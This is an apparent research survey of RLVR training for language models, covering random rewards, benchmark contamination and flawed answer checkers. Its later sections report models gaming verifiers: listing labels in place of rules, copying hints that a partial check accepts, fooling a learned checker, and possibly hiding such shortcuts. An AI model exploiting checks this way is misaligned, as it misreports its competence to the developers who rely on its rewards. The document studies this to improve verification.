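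*On average, the updates make likely behaviour even more likely.* A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so it can receive the upward correction but never the downward one. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses the upper limit at 0.024, so even a small rise can trigger the downward correction. In the experiments, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

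Qwen2.5-Math already used code in most of its responses, and those responses were right about twice as often as the rest. The Llama models had no such habit for the rewards to strengthen. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code almost all the time, but its code was poor.

To test the argument, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways. One was to delete it from the program. The other two changed the batch sizes so that the algorithm made only one update from each set of rollouts. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and made code more common when clipping was on, but the researchers found no reliable gain when it was off.

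This evidence is weaker than it looks. The runs with changed batch sizes also trained less, making only an eighth as many updates. The runs with clipping deleted made the full number of updates, but their results varied widely and some reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper treated clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

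### Whether clipping is large enough

Mao, Yu and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, prove the first step, that a coin-toss reward carries no information about which responses are correct. The other three steps are disputed.

To test whether GRPO favours likely behaviour, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a simple bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. GRPO drifted toward the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without GRPO's modifications, did not. When they trained language models with random rewards, accuracy could rise or fall under GRPO and PPO, but stayed flat under two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL. GRPO therefore seems to favour likely behaviour, but this does not guarantee higher accuracy.

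Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that clipping has an effect but argue that it is too small to explain the gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated, using typical training values, that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

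That comparison is inconclusive because it ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages to zero, while a bias pushes the same way each time. Over $n$ updates, independent noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and a constant push in proportion to $n$, so a push 17 times smaller than the noise would match it after about 17², or roughly 300, updates.

Chen and colleagues' training runs are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. In several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported. Clipping made the model's responses less varied, as the explanation predicts, but less variety did not reliably improve accuracy. The two groups used different prompts, and results varied a lot between runs, so neither set of experiments refutes the other.

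Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math series, including in a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The Llama model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not gain in their experiments, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped gaining when they trained it on harder problems.

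They conclude that what matters is how strong the model is relative to the training problems. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct ones, they measure how much of the advantage that correct responses should receive is lost to random rewards. The average loss is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the average loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The random variation in the loss shrinks in the same proportion, which may explain why training is steadier for accurate models. But the formula also gives 1.75 for 2 correct rollouts, so it doesn't by itself separate strong models from weak ones. The average loss also equals the entire advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the correct responses. Random rewards therefore don't favour correctness on average, and the formula cannot explain why accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues add that in strong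 models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this doesn't explain the rise either.

### Code or remembered answers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* mostly accepts the account of clipping but disputes which behaviour clipping strengthens. It argues that the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math before its release included the test problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination, and that training on random rewards makes the model recall those answers more reliably.

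To look for it, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

| Model and test | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |

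LiveMathBench was released after the Qwen models. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of them before. The AIME results fit this explanation too. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones. The spurious gains also mostly vanished on the 2025 problems.

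This account also fits the same researchers' experiment on newly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards brought steady gains. Each expression had 5 or 10 steps, and the correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the true value. With 5 steps, the spurious rewards brought at most small, unstable improvements, which the researchers attribute to learning the format, and with 10 steps these improvements faded. In their explanation, a remembered answer consists of tokens the model is already almost sure of, and clipping strengthens those. A typical token in the unfamiliar arithmetic has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping can raise or lower that probability and has little overall effect.

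Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling stored solutions. After training on spurious rewards, the model became more certain of the answer tokens but less able to predict the text of the question. The researchers traced this to middle layers 18 to 20, which trigger retrieval of a stored solution, and to later layers that adapt the model's internal activity to that solution.

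Contamination and code reasoning are compatible explanations, however, because a model can have learned a problem together with a solution in Python. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found code in some of the answers Qwen gave to incomplete problems. The arithmetic experiment does not separate the two explanations. If random rewards only strengthen a working method the model already uses, they should fail on any task where it has no such method, whether or not it has seen the problems. Chen and colleagues offer their Llama result as evidence against contamination, but they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the model their Llama model came from and the model it imitated.

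### The same coin tosses for two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B improved on synthetic word problems that resembled those in GSM8K but did not exist when the model was trained, so contamination cannot account for the gains. The model's developers published copies of it from many points in its original training.

Mao and colleagues compared a copy from the end of the first training stage with one from soon after the start of the second. The first stage used mostly web text, and the second added material chosen for particular tasks. They collected responses from each copy, assigned random rewards, and trained both copies on the same responses and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination.

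| Source of the responses | Model in training | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of responses. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many correct and wrong responses receive a reward, but here those numbers were the same for both models, so the difference must lie in the models themselves. Mao and colleagues describe it as a dormant capability, something a model can almost do and further training can bring out.

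Another experiment used random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised one copy's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The rewards and questions contained no information about how to solve a problem, so the instruction must have been enough to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthened.

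The best scores give too favourable an impression, since the 68.5% is the highest of 32 runs and the average gains in the table are far below the best. When Mao and colleagues let models write new responses during training, the later copy gained 26.8 points on average, but only because four of eight runs did very well. Across twelve copies from the second training stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Random rewards can work on clean problems, but unreliably. Shao and colleagues' flat result for the finished OLMo2-7B may also be weak evidence about the OLMo family, since copies of a single model differ this much.

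### Strategy without information about correctness

Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the answer, the Python reward can change a model's method without any bias from clipping, because it consistently favours one kind of response. It never checks an answer, yet it raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-Math models. A reward can therefore improve a score by changing a model's strategy, without carrying any information about which answers are right.

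Several groups also agree that the result depends on the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, link the success of training to whether the model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour. They also found that the effect of spurious rewards depends on the training prompts. *Mirage or Method?* identifies a similar condition, that the untrained model can already solve the task within several attempts.

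The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test a training method on several model families and run spurious rewards as a control. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, only 7.7 more than with random rewards. Random-reward runs vary so much that a single control run could make that advantage look much larger or smaller than it is.

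## Answer checks that reject correct answers

An answer-string check compares a model's answer with a reference answer. Most of its mistakes are false negatives, in which a correct answer gets no reward because it is written in a form its rules don't cover.

| Reference | Response | Why a check may reject it |
|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | `0.5` | String equality compares characters, not values |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | The final full stop stays in the extracted text |
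| `102` | The answer is 102. | The extractor reads only boxes |
| `\frac{1}{3}` | `\frac{12}{36}` | The program does not reduce fractions |
| `(-\infty,-5)` | `k < -5` | One is an interval, the other an inequality |
| `\frac{\pi}{4}` | `45^\circ` | The program does not convert degrees to radians |

Some of these cases depend on what the designer wants. A teacher who asks for a fraction in lowest terms would also reject 12/36.

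### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A checker can also fail to return a verdict because its parser crashes on the answer or the comparison takes too long. The policy may then receive a reward of 0, just as it may when the checker wrongly rejects an answer. Developers can prevent crashes by improving the parser, but they need to improve the comparison to fix wrong verdicts.

Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* reports a checker's coverage, the share of inputs on which the checker returns any verdict within five seconds. Without this figure, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

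### An audit with rewritten answers

Xin tested four checker configurations without anyone having to grade answers. Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Many of the rules cannot change an answer's meaning, such as adding a space or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, so any rejection after such a change is a false negative. Other rules made the answer wrong, to test for false positives. The four configurations together produced 307,420 verdicts.

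The table covers the rewrites that preserve meaning. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checker, appears twice because it can look for answers written in LaTeX or as plain expressions.

| Checker | Coverage | Accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 100% | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
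| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The cascade compares strings, then numerical values, and then uses an algebra program. It accepted every rewritten answer that it finished checking. Its only failures were crashes or timeouts, including on every set and unreduced fraction.

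The scores in Xin, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, were not measured on quite the same inputs, because each checker's score includes only the kinds of rewrite that it is meant to handle. Xin nevertheless describes the inputs as identical. The string normaliser's score, for example, leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Over all 31,266 rewrites, Xin's counts imply acceptance rates of about 42% for Math-Verify with plain expressions, 80% for Math-Verify with LaTeX, and 87% for each of the other two checkers. The gap is still large, and the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

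Most of the failures in the audit have a simpler cause than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which Hugging Face had blamed for similar failures. Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed, and a developer could strip either in a line or two of code.

The 93.0% figure also reflects the mix of rewrites in the audit, because half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify with LaTeX rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets caused only 3.8% of its failures because the audit contained few of them. The mix of errors would be different for a model that often answers with sets.

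Even putting a correct answer in a box can cause a rejection, depending on how the developer combines the programs. The string normaliser doesn't extract answers from boxes, so on its own it rejected every boxed answer. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of boxed answers when set to extract LaTeX, but only 8.0% when set to extract plain expressions.

### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The audit also found a false positive in the cascade's numerical step. That step accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $g$ if the relative error is small enough:

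$$\frac{|a-g|}{|g|} \le 0.0001$$

The rule accepts an answer if its relative error is at most 0.0001, so for a reference $g$ it permits an absolute error of $0.0001\,g$. This is 1 at a reference of 10,000 and 100 at a reference of one million. An answer of 10,001 is therefore exactly at the limit and passes when the reference is 10,000, but an answer of 1,001 fails when the reference is 1,000, because its relative error is 0.001, ten times the limit.

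The results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate on these answers was 16.0%, which does not show the threshold.

Xin did not train any models, so the effect on a policy is unknown. The policy cannot choose the size of the reference answer, so it can exploit the error only to a limited extent. But on counting problems with large answers, a near miss gets the same reward as the exact number, so training does not reinforce the extra care needed to be exact. The 10% tolerance in the decimal-sum experiments had this effect on every question, and learning stalled. Developers can avoid the problem by requiring whole numbers to match exactly and allowing a tolerance only for decimals.

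### Rejections of real model answers

Testing a checker on rewritten answers shows which correct strings it wrongly rejects, but not how often models write them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often this happens on more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered each problem four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then reviewed these rejections and agreed that 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

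The checker rejected correct answers mainly because the reference or the response contained ordinary language. One question was which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference answer is a full sentence, and the checker rejected "stopped". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third. Xu and colleagues also count some rounded answers as correct, such as 1.3% for 1.27%, which a stricter judge might reject.

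The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct. The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly suggests that it is a share of all responses. It also differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. Suppose a checker accepts 700 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and rejects 300. If 38.5% of the rejected responses are correct, that is about 115 responses, and the false negative rate is 115/815, or 14%.

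*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. It compared three checkers with the judgments of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that agreed closely with two human graders. On mathematics, every checker had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts ($1-\rho^-$), on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

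| Checker | Average of four mathematics sets | Hardest mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching, from the training library verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

A rule-based checker misses between 7% and 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and about half or more of correct science answers. It also missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for rules to recognize. On one such problem, the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four items from $n$, and the checker rejected the expanded formula $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

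### What the policy learns from rejections

A policy trained with a string-equality check learns to use the notation of the reference answers, just as one trained with a box-only check learns to box its answers. If most references are fractions, the policy learns to write fractions, and the check then rarely rejects its correct answers.

Policies have adapted their output to checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that learned to add `\boxed{}` to pass Math-Verify. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues trained models that stopped using `\[` and one that stopped using English.

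A policy can learn the form an answer check accepts only if that form is consistent. If some reference answers are fractions and others are decimals, and the questions don't indicate which is expected, no single form will always pass. The policy can adopt the more common form, but its correct answers to the other questions still receive no reward. Those rejections affect training much like random errors in the reward.

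The policy learns nothing from a question if the checker rejects the whole group of responses. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems, Prime Verifier rejected every response in about 50% of the groups early in training, while the language-model judges did so in only 35%. For roughly 15% of the questions, the policy had therefore produced a correct answer but received no signal from it. Rejections also tend to cluster by question. In another audit by Xin, which Gupta and Joshi cite, the correlation between errors in the same group of eight responses was 0.53, though differences in question difficulty may explain part of it.

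Developers often avoid wrongly rejecting correct answers by leaving out questions whose answers are hard to check, but then the model isn't trained on those questions. Xu and colleagues built a test called HardVerify-Math from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.6% on it after training with Prime Verifier on problems whose answers are hard to check, and 53.0% after training on problems with simple answers. The two training sets came from different collections, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

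More computation may not make up for errors in the answer check. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with false positives and false negatives artificially added to the reward. The resulting loss in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per question. This counts against the prediction that imperfect checks only slow learning, at least within the training budgets studied.

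### Three repairs

Two of the repairs use a language model to recheck rejected answers. Rechecking accepted answers would help little, because rule-based checkers are almost always right when they accept an answer. The third repair keeps most verdicts and adjusts the policy update for the checker's estimated error rate.

| Repair | Gain in average accuracy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model after Prime Verifier (TinyV) | 2.6 and 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
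| Reasoning model after Math-Verify | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Gradient correction with real checkers | 1.2 to 2.8 points | A second check of about 10% of rejections |

The gains come from different tests and training sets, so the table does not rank the methods.

TinyV is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples to read a question, a reference answer and a rejected answer, and reply only "True" or "False". A version that wrote out its reasoning first worked about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

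Most of TinyV's benefit appeared on HardVerify-Math. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on that test, but its average over the three standard tests rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 on the standard tests. The training set also favoured the method, since Xu and colleagues selected problems known to cause false negatives. But they scored the standard tests with Prime Verifier, which would miss any improvement in answers it cannot parse.

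Huang and colleagues used a DeepSeek reasoning model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, without training it to check answers. It works through each comparison step by step, which helps explain why it needs more computation. With this second check, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with Math-Verify alone.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two versions of the gradient correction. The backward correction uses both error rates to turn the observed reward $\tilde r$ into an estimate that averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones:

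$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With no false positives and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so it earns 1 on average. The denominator, 0.8, is Youden's index $J$, and dividing by it magnifies the noise when $J$ is small. The correction has to follow GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, because this step would cancel any earlier shifting or scaling of the rewards.

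The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It weights the terms of the update so that their average points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. For example, an accepted response can get a weight of $\rho^-$ and a rejected one $-(1-\rho^-)$. If $\rho^-$ is 0.2, a correct response averages $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, while a wrong one averages $-J$. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of only the wrong responses, which leaves more for the correct ones. The false positive rate affects the size of the average update but not its direction, as long as $J$ is positive.

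Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with artificial errors tied to the answer's format. The gains with real checkers were much smaller.

Both versions assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. Real checkers reject answers written in particular forms, and an average rate cannot be used to identify which rejected answers were right. If every answer in a group is rejected, a second model can find the correct one among them, but there is no accepted answer for the correction to favour. The forward correction also failed in a study where the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

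### Why a more accurate checker may add little

xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying a fixed set of responses. As a training reward, it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more, according to Gupta and Joshi.

One reason is that Math-Verify already rewards most correct mathematics answers. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, adding the second model raised recall on the training problems from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986. For every 1,000 correct responses, the combined check rewards 33 more of them, but also about nine more wrong ones. Those extra false positives could matter even though there are few of them, because the policy may learn to produce them. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of the same small model for checking. It had better recall, but the policy learned to fool it, and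 the best score was only 55.6%.

The value of recovering a wrongly rejected answer also depends on the rest of its group. If the other seven responses to a question are wrong, recovering the eighth gives a strong signal to a group that had none. If the other seven are correct and accepted, recovering it only removes a misleading penalty. Classification accuracy counts both cases equally.

Such tests also use a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training changes how it writes. Many of the wrongly rejected answers that a better checker would accept are in forms the policy would have stopped using anyway.

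By this reasoning, a better checker should help most where the rules reject many correct answers and the policy cannot easily adapt. The science results weakly support this. Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct science answers, and adding a model trained to check answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%, a difference of seven questions.

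## Checks that accept wrong answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematics answer, partly because a model is unlikely to write the reference number by accident. Checks that test only part of the task, such as which option the model picked or whether a program passes three tests, can more easily accept wrong answers. So can checks that rely on a language model's judgment, which may depend on the style of a response as well as its content.

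### Lucky answers in multiple choice

To check a multiple-choice answer, a program only has to compare a letter with the key. The model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning, either by guessing or because the wrong options, called distractors, are easy to rule out. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability that faulty reasoning still reaches the key as

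$$P(\text{key} \mid \text{faulty reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the probability that the model picks the key for some other reason, such as implausible distractors. Multiplying the result by the share of responses with faulty reasoning gives the share of all responses that are rewarded despite faulty reasoning.

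Suppose half of a model's responses contain faulty reasoning and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The table shows the share of all responses that contain faulty reasoning and earn a reward.

| Options | Weak distractors ($s = 0.4$) | Strong distractors ($s = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% |

Adding options reduces only the guessing term, and better distractors reduce only the other term. Guo and colleagues measured both effects on responses from two small models. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to assess whether the reasoning was sound, and people then checked its assessments. The share of responses with undeserved rewards fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. In a separate set of medical questions, rewriting the distractors lowered the share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

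Guessing on multiple-choice questions is a random error. If sound reasoning always leads to the correct option and faulty reasoning always ends in a guess among all $n$ options, Youden's index is $1 - 1/n$, or 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten. By the rule for random errors, guessing should only slow learning. Ruling out weak distractors is different because a policy can learn to do it instead of working out the answer.

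To separate the two, Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with only the correct answer and one distractor, so a guess was right half the time in every condition. The distractor was either the wrong answer the model chose least often, a random one, or the one it chose most often. The table shows accuracy on new questions with ten options.

| Distractors in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
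|---|---|---|
| Weakest one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Training with the weakest distractor lowered scores by 3.9 and 7.1 points compared with the strongest, though the chance of a lucky guess was the same. With the weakest distractor, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt, and their responses became shorter. The models were probably skipping the reasoning. Questions that a model always gets right also stop contributing to training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shortcut. Scores with the strongest distractor were less than a point higher than with a random one, so avoiding very weak distractors matters more than finding the strongest.

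Training with all nine distractors helps partly because it matches the format of a ten-option test. The Llama model trained with two options scored 80.3% on two-option questions, compared with 77.0% for the one trained with ten. On ten-option questions, the model trained with ten did better. Models generally did best when the test had about as many options as their training questions, so reducing rewards for lucky guesses did not improve scores on every test.

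Guo and colleagues also developed a method that repeatedly replaces weak distractors with wrong answers that the model tends to choose. After training on the revised questions, average accuracy on five medical tests was 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.9% and 49.5% after training on the original questions. The paper's headline gains are larger, at just over 3 points, because they compare the models with their accuracy before training. Generating distractors can also create false negatives, where a correct answer is marked wrong. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator produced the correct answer under another name, such as thiamine for vitamin B1, and a further check removed it.

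### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Some checks test an answer only on examples the model has already seen. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must find a short rule that explains the directions.

Suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. One valid rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could instead write that `train0` goes east and `train1` goes west. This repeats the question, but a checker that tests only whether the predicted directions are right accepts it.

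Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames the trains and cars before testing the answer. If `train0` becomes `t1` and `train1` becomes `t2`, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it contains the old names.

Two copies of a reasoning version of OLMo3-7B were trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the label-only checker and the other by the renaming checker. Both checkers scored both copies throughout. For the copy trained with the label-only checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label-only score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

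The list works on every puzzle, however hard the rule is to find, and released models used it mainly on difficult ones. Among 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano gave answers that passed only the label check on 368, while the full GPT-5 did so on 4. GPT-5 mini did so on more than 80 at high reasoning effort and on none at low effort. Some of the answers were worded as rules but named specific cars, so that they covered exactly the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle asks for a rule, and the models put their list into that form.

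Helff and colleagues also report that only models with RLVR training used the shortcut. This comparison is weaker evidence than their training experiment because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models known to have had RLVR training never used the shortcut. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training than its predecessor, used it 13 times. The training experiment isolates the effect of the checker, but with one run per checker on one kind of puzzle.

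Renaming also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that listed each eastbound train's full combination of colors, lengths and loads would still pass, though it would not explain anything either. To reject such a rule, a checker would have to test it on new trains or limit how long the rule can be.

### Copying a hint when the check reads two digits

In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the model must replace each digit of an input with two digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, for example, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The checker checks only the last two of the answer's twelve digits, and the model can copy those two from a hint in the prompt.

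Training used only 320 sampled responses. The table shows the share of each kind of response on test questions, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong but accepted | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Rejected | 30.5% | 0.6% |

A copied hint and a correct solution both earned a reward of 1, so the rejected responses probably explain the collapse. Before this training, Moya and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, copied hints, and correct solutions with the last digit changed. If most of the rejected responses came from attempts to solve the problem, those attempts earned a reward only about half the time, while copying earned one almost every time. GRPO would then strengthen copying at the expense of solving. The "python" verifier caused a collapse in much the same way, because writing the word earned the reward more reliably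 than doing the arithmetic.

Starting with fewer rejected responses did not prevent the collapse. When 19.5% of the initial responses were rejected and 31.2% were correct, the share of correct responses fell to 0.5%. But copied hints were also more common at the start in that case, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fewer rejections from the effect of more copied hints.

Moya and colleagues' remedy was to label a quarter of the accepted responses, which took only about 72 labels per run in this small setting.

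### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Programming rewards can also accept wrong answers, because a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive. In the experiments with trains and digits, the researchers chose the flaw, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws in a test suite that developers use for training.

MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and kept everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the experiment.

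About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct, because some of the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. By that estimate, about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong.

Models trained with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward than models trained with the extra tests, but scored almost the same on new problems, where the models trained with the extra tests were 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). This interval rules out a loss of 1.5 points or more, which was the criterion Zhang had set in advance.

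That criterion is generous, because training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, and a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain. The interval is more informative because it excludes a loss of more than about three quarters of a point, but even a loss of that size could be a substantial part of what the models learned.

Zhang also looked for signs that the policy was learning to exploit the weak tests and found none. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In the largest persistent leak, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and a search found no programs written to cheat the tests. In 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the weak tests as among the trained models'. Zhang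 concludes that training with the weak tests selects errors the model already makes and does not teach it to exploit the tests.

Two other small models gave similar results for where the leaks occurred and how many of the rewarded errors were real. Longer runs of 800 steps on two models also showed no growth in undeserved rewards, though for one model the test was too weak to rule out a modest increase.

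### Why the weak tests did so little harm

The wrong programs did not become more common, even though training sometimes directly reinforced them. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only programs that failed those tests received a positive advantage. The errors existed before training, but that cannot fully explain why they did not spread, because the digit model also copied hints before its reinforcement learning, and copying then became dominant.

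One difference is that the wrong programs had no common pattern. A model can list labels for any set of trains and copy the hint in any digit problem, so every reward strengthens a habit that will be rewarded again. A program that mishandles one unusual input may pass the tests for its own problem but is no use on the next, so the policy would have to learn each mistake separately.

The model also produced these programs by trying to solve the problem. Rewarding them makes correct programs more likely too, whereas rewarding a copied hint teaches the model to copy instead of solving the problem. But rewarding real attempts isn't enough to prevent harm. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, a tolerance of 10% also rewarded attempts that came close to the right answer, and learning still stalled.

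Unlike the tolerance, which applied to every sum, the weak tests affected only some of the programming problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem before training and used them to mark 77 of the 250 problems as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Most problems therefore still gave an accurate signal. Wrong answers made up a much smaller share of the rewarded responses than in the digit task, where they started at 56%.

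No experiment varies these differences one at a time, and the programming models were small and their tasks short. Helff and colleagues' OLMo model found its shortcut after about 250 steps, so 400 steps can be enough, but a larger model, or one trained on longer programs, might still learn a habit that works across problems. Qwen showed one possible sign of local damage, gaining 1.6 points less on new problems with weak tests when it trained with the original tests, but another model showed the opposite pattern.

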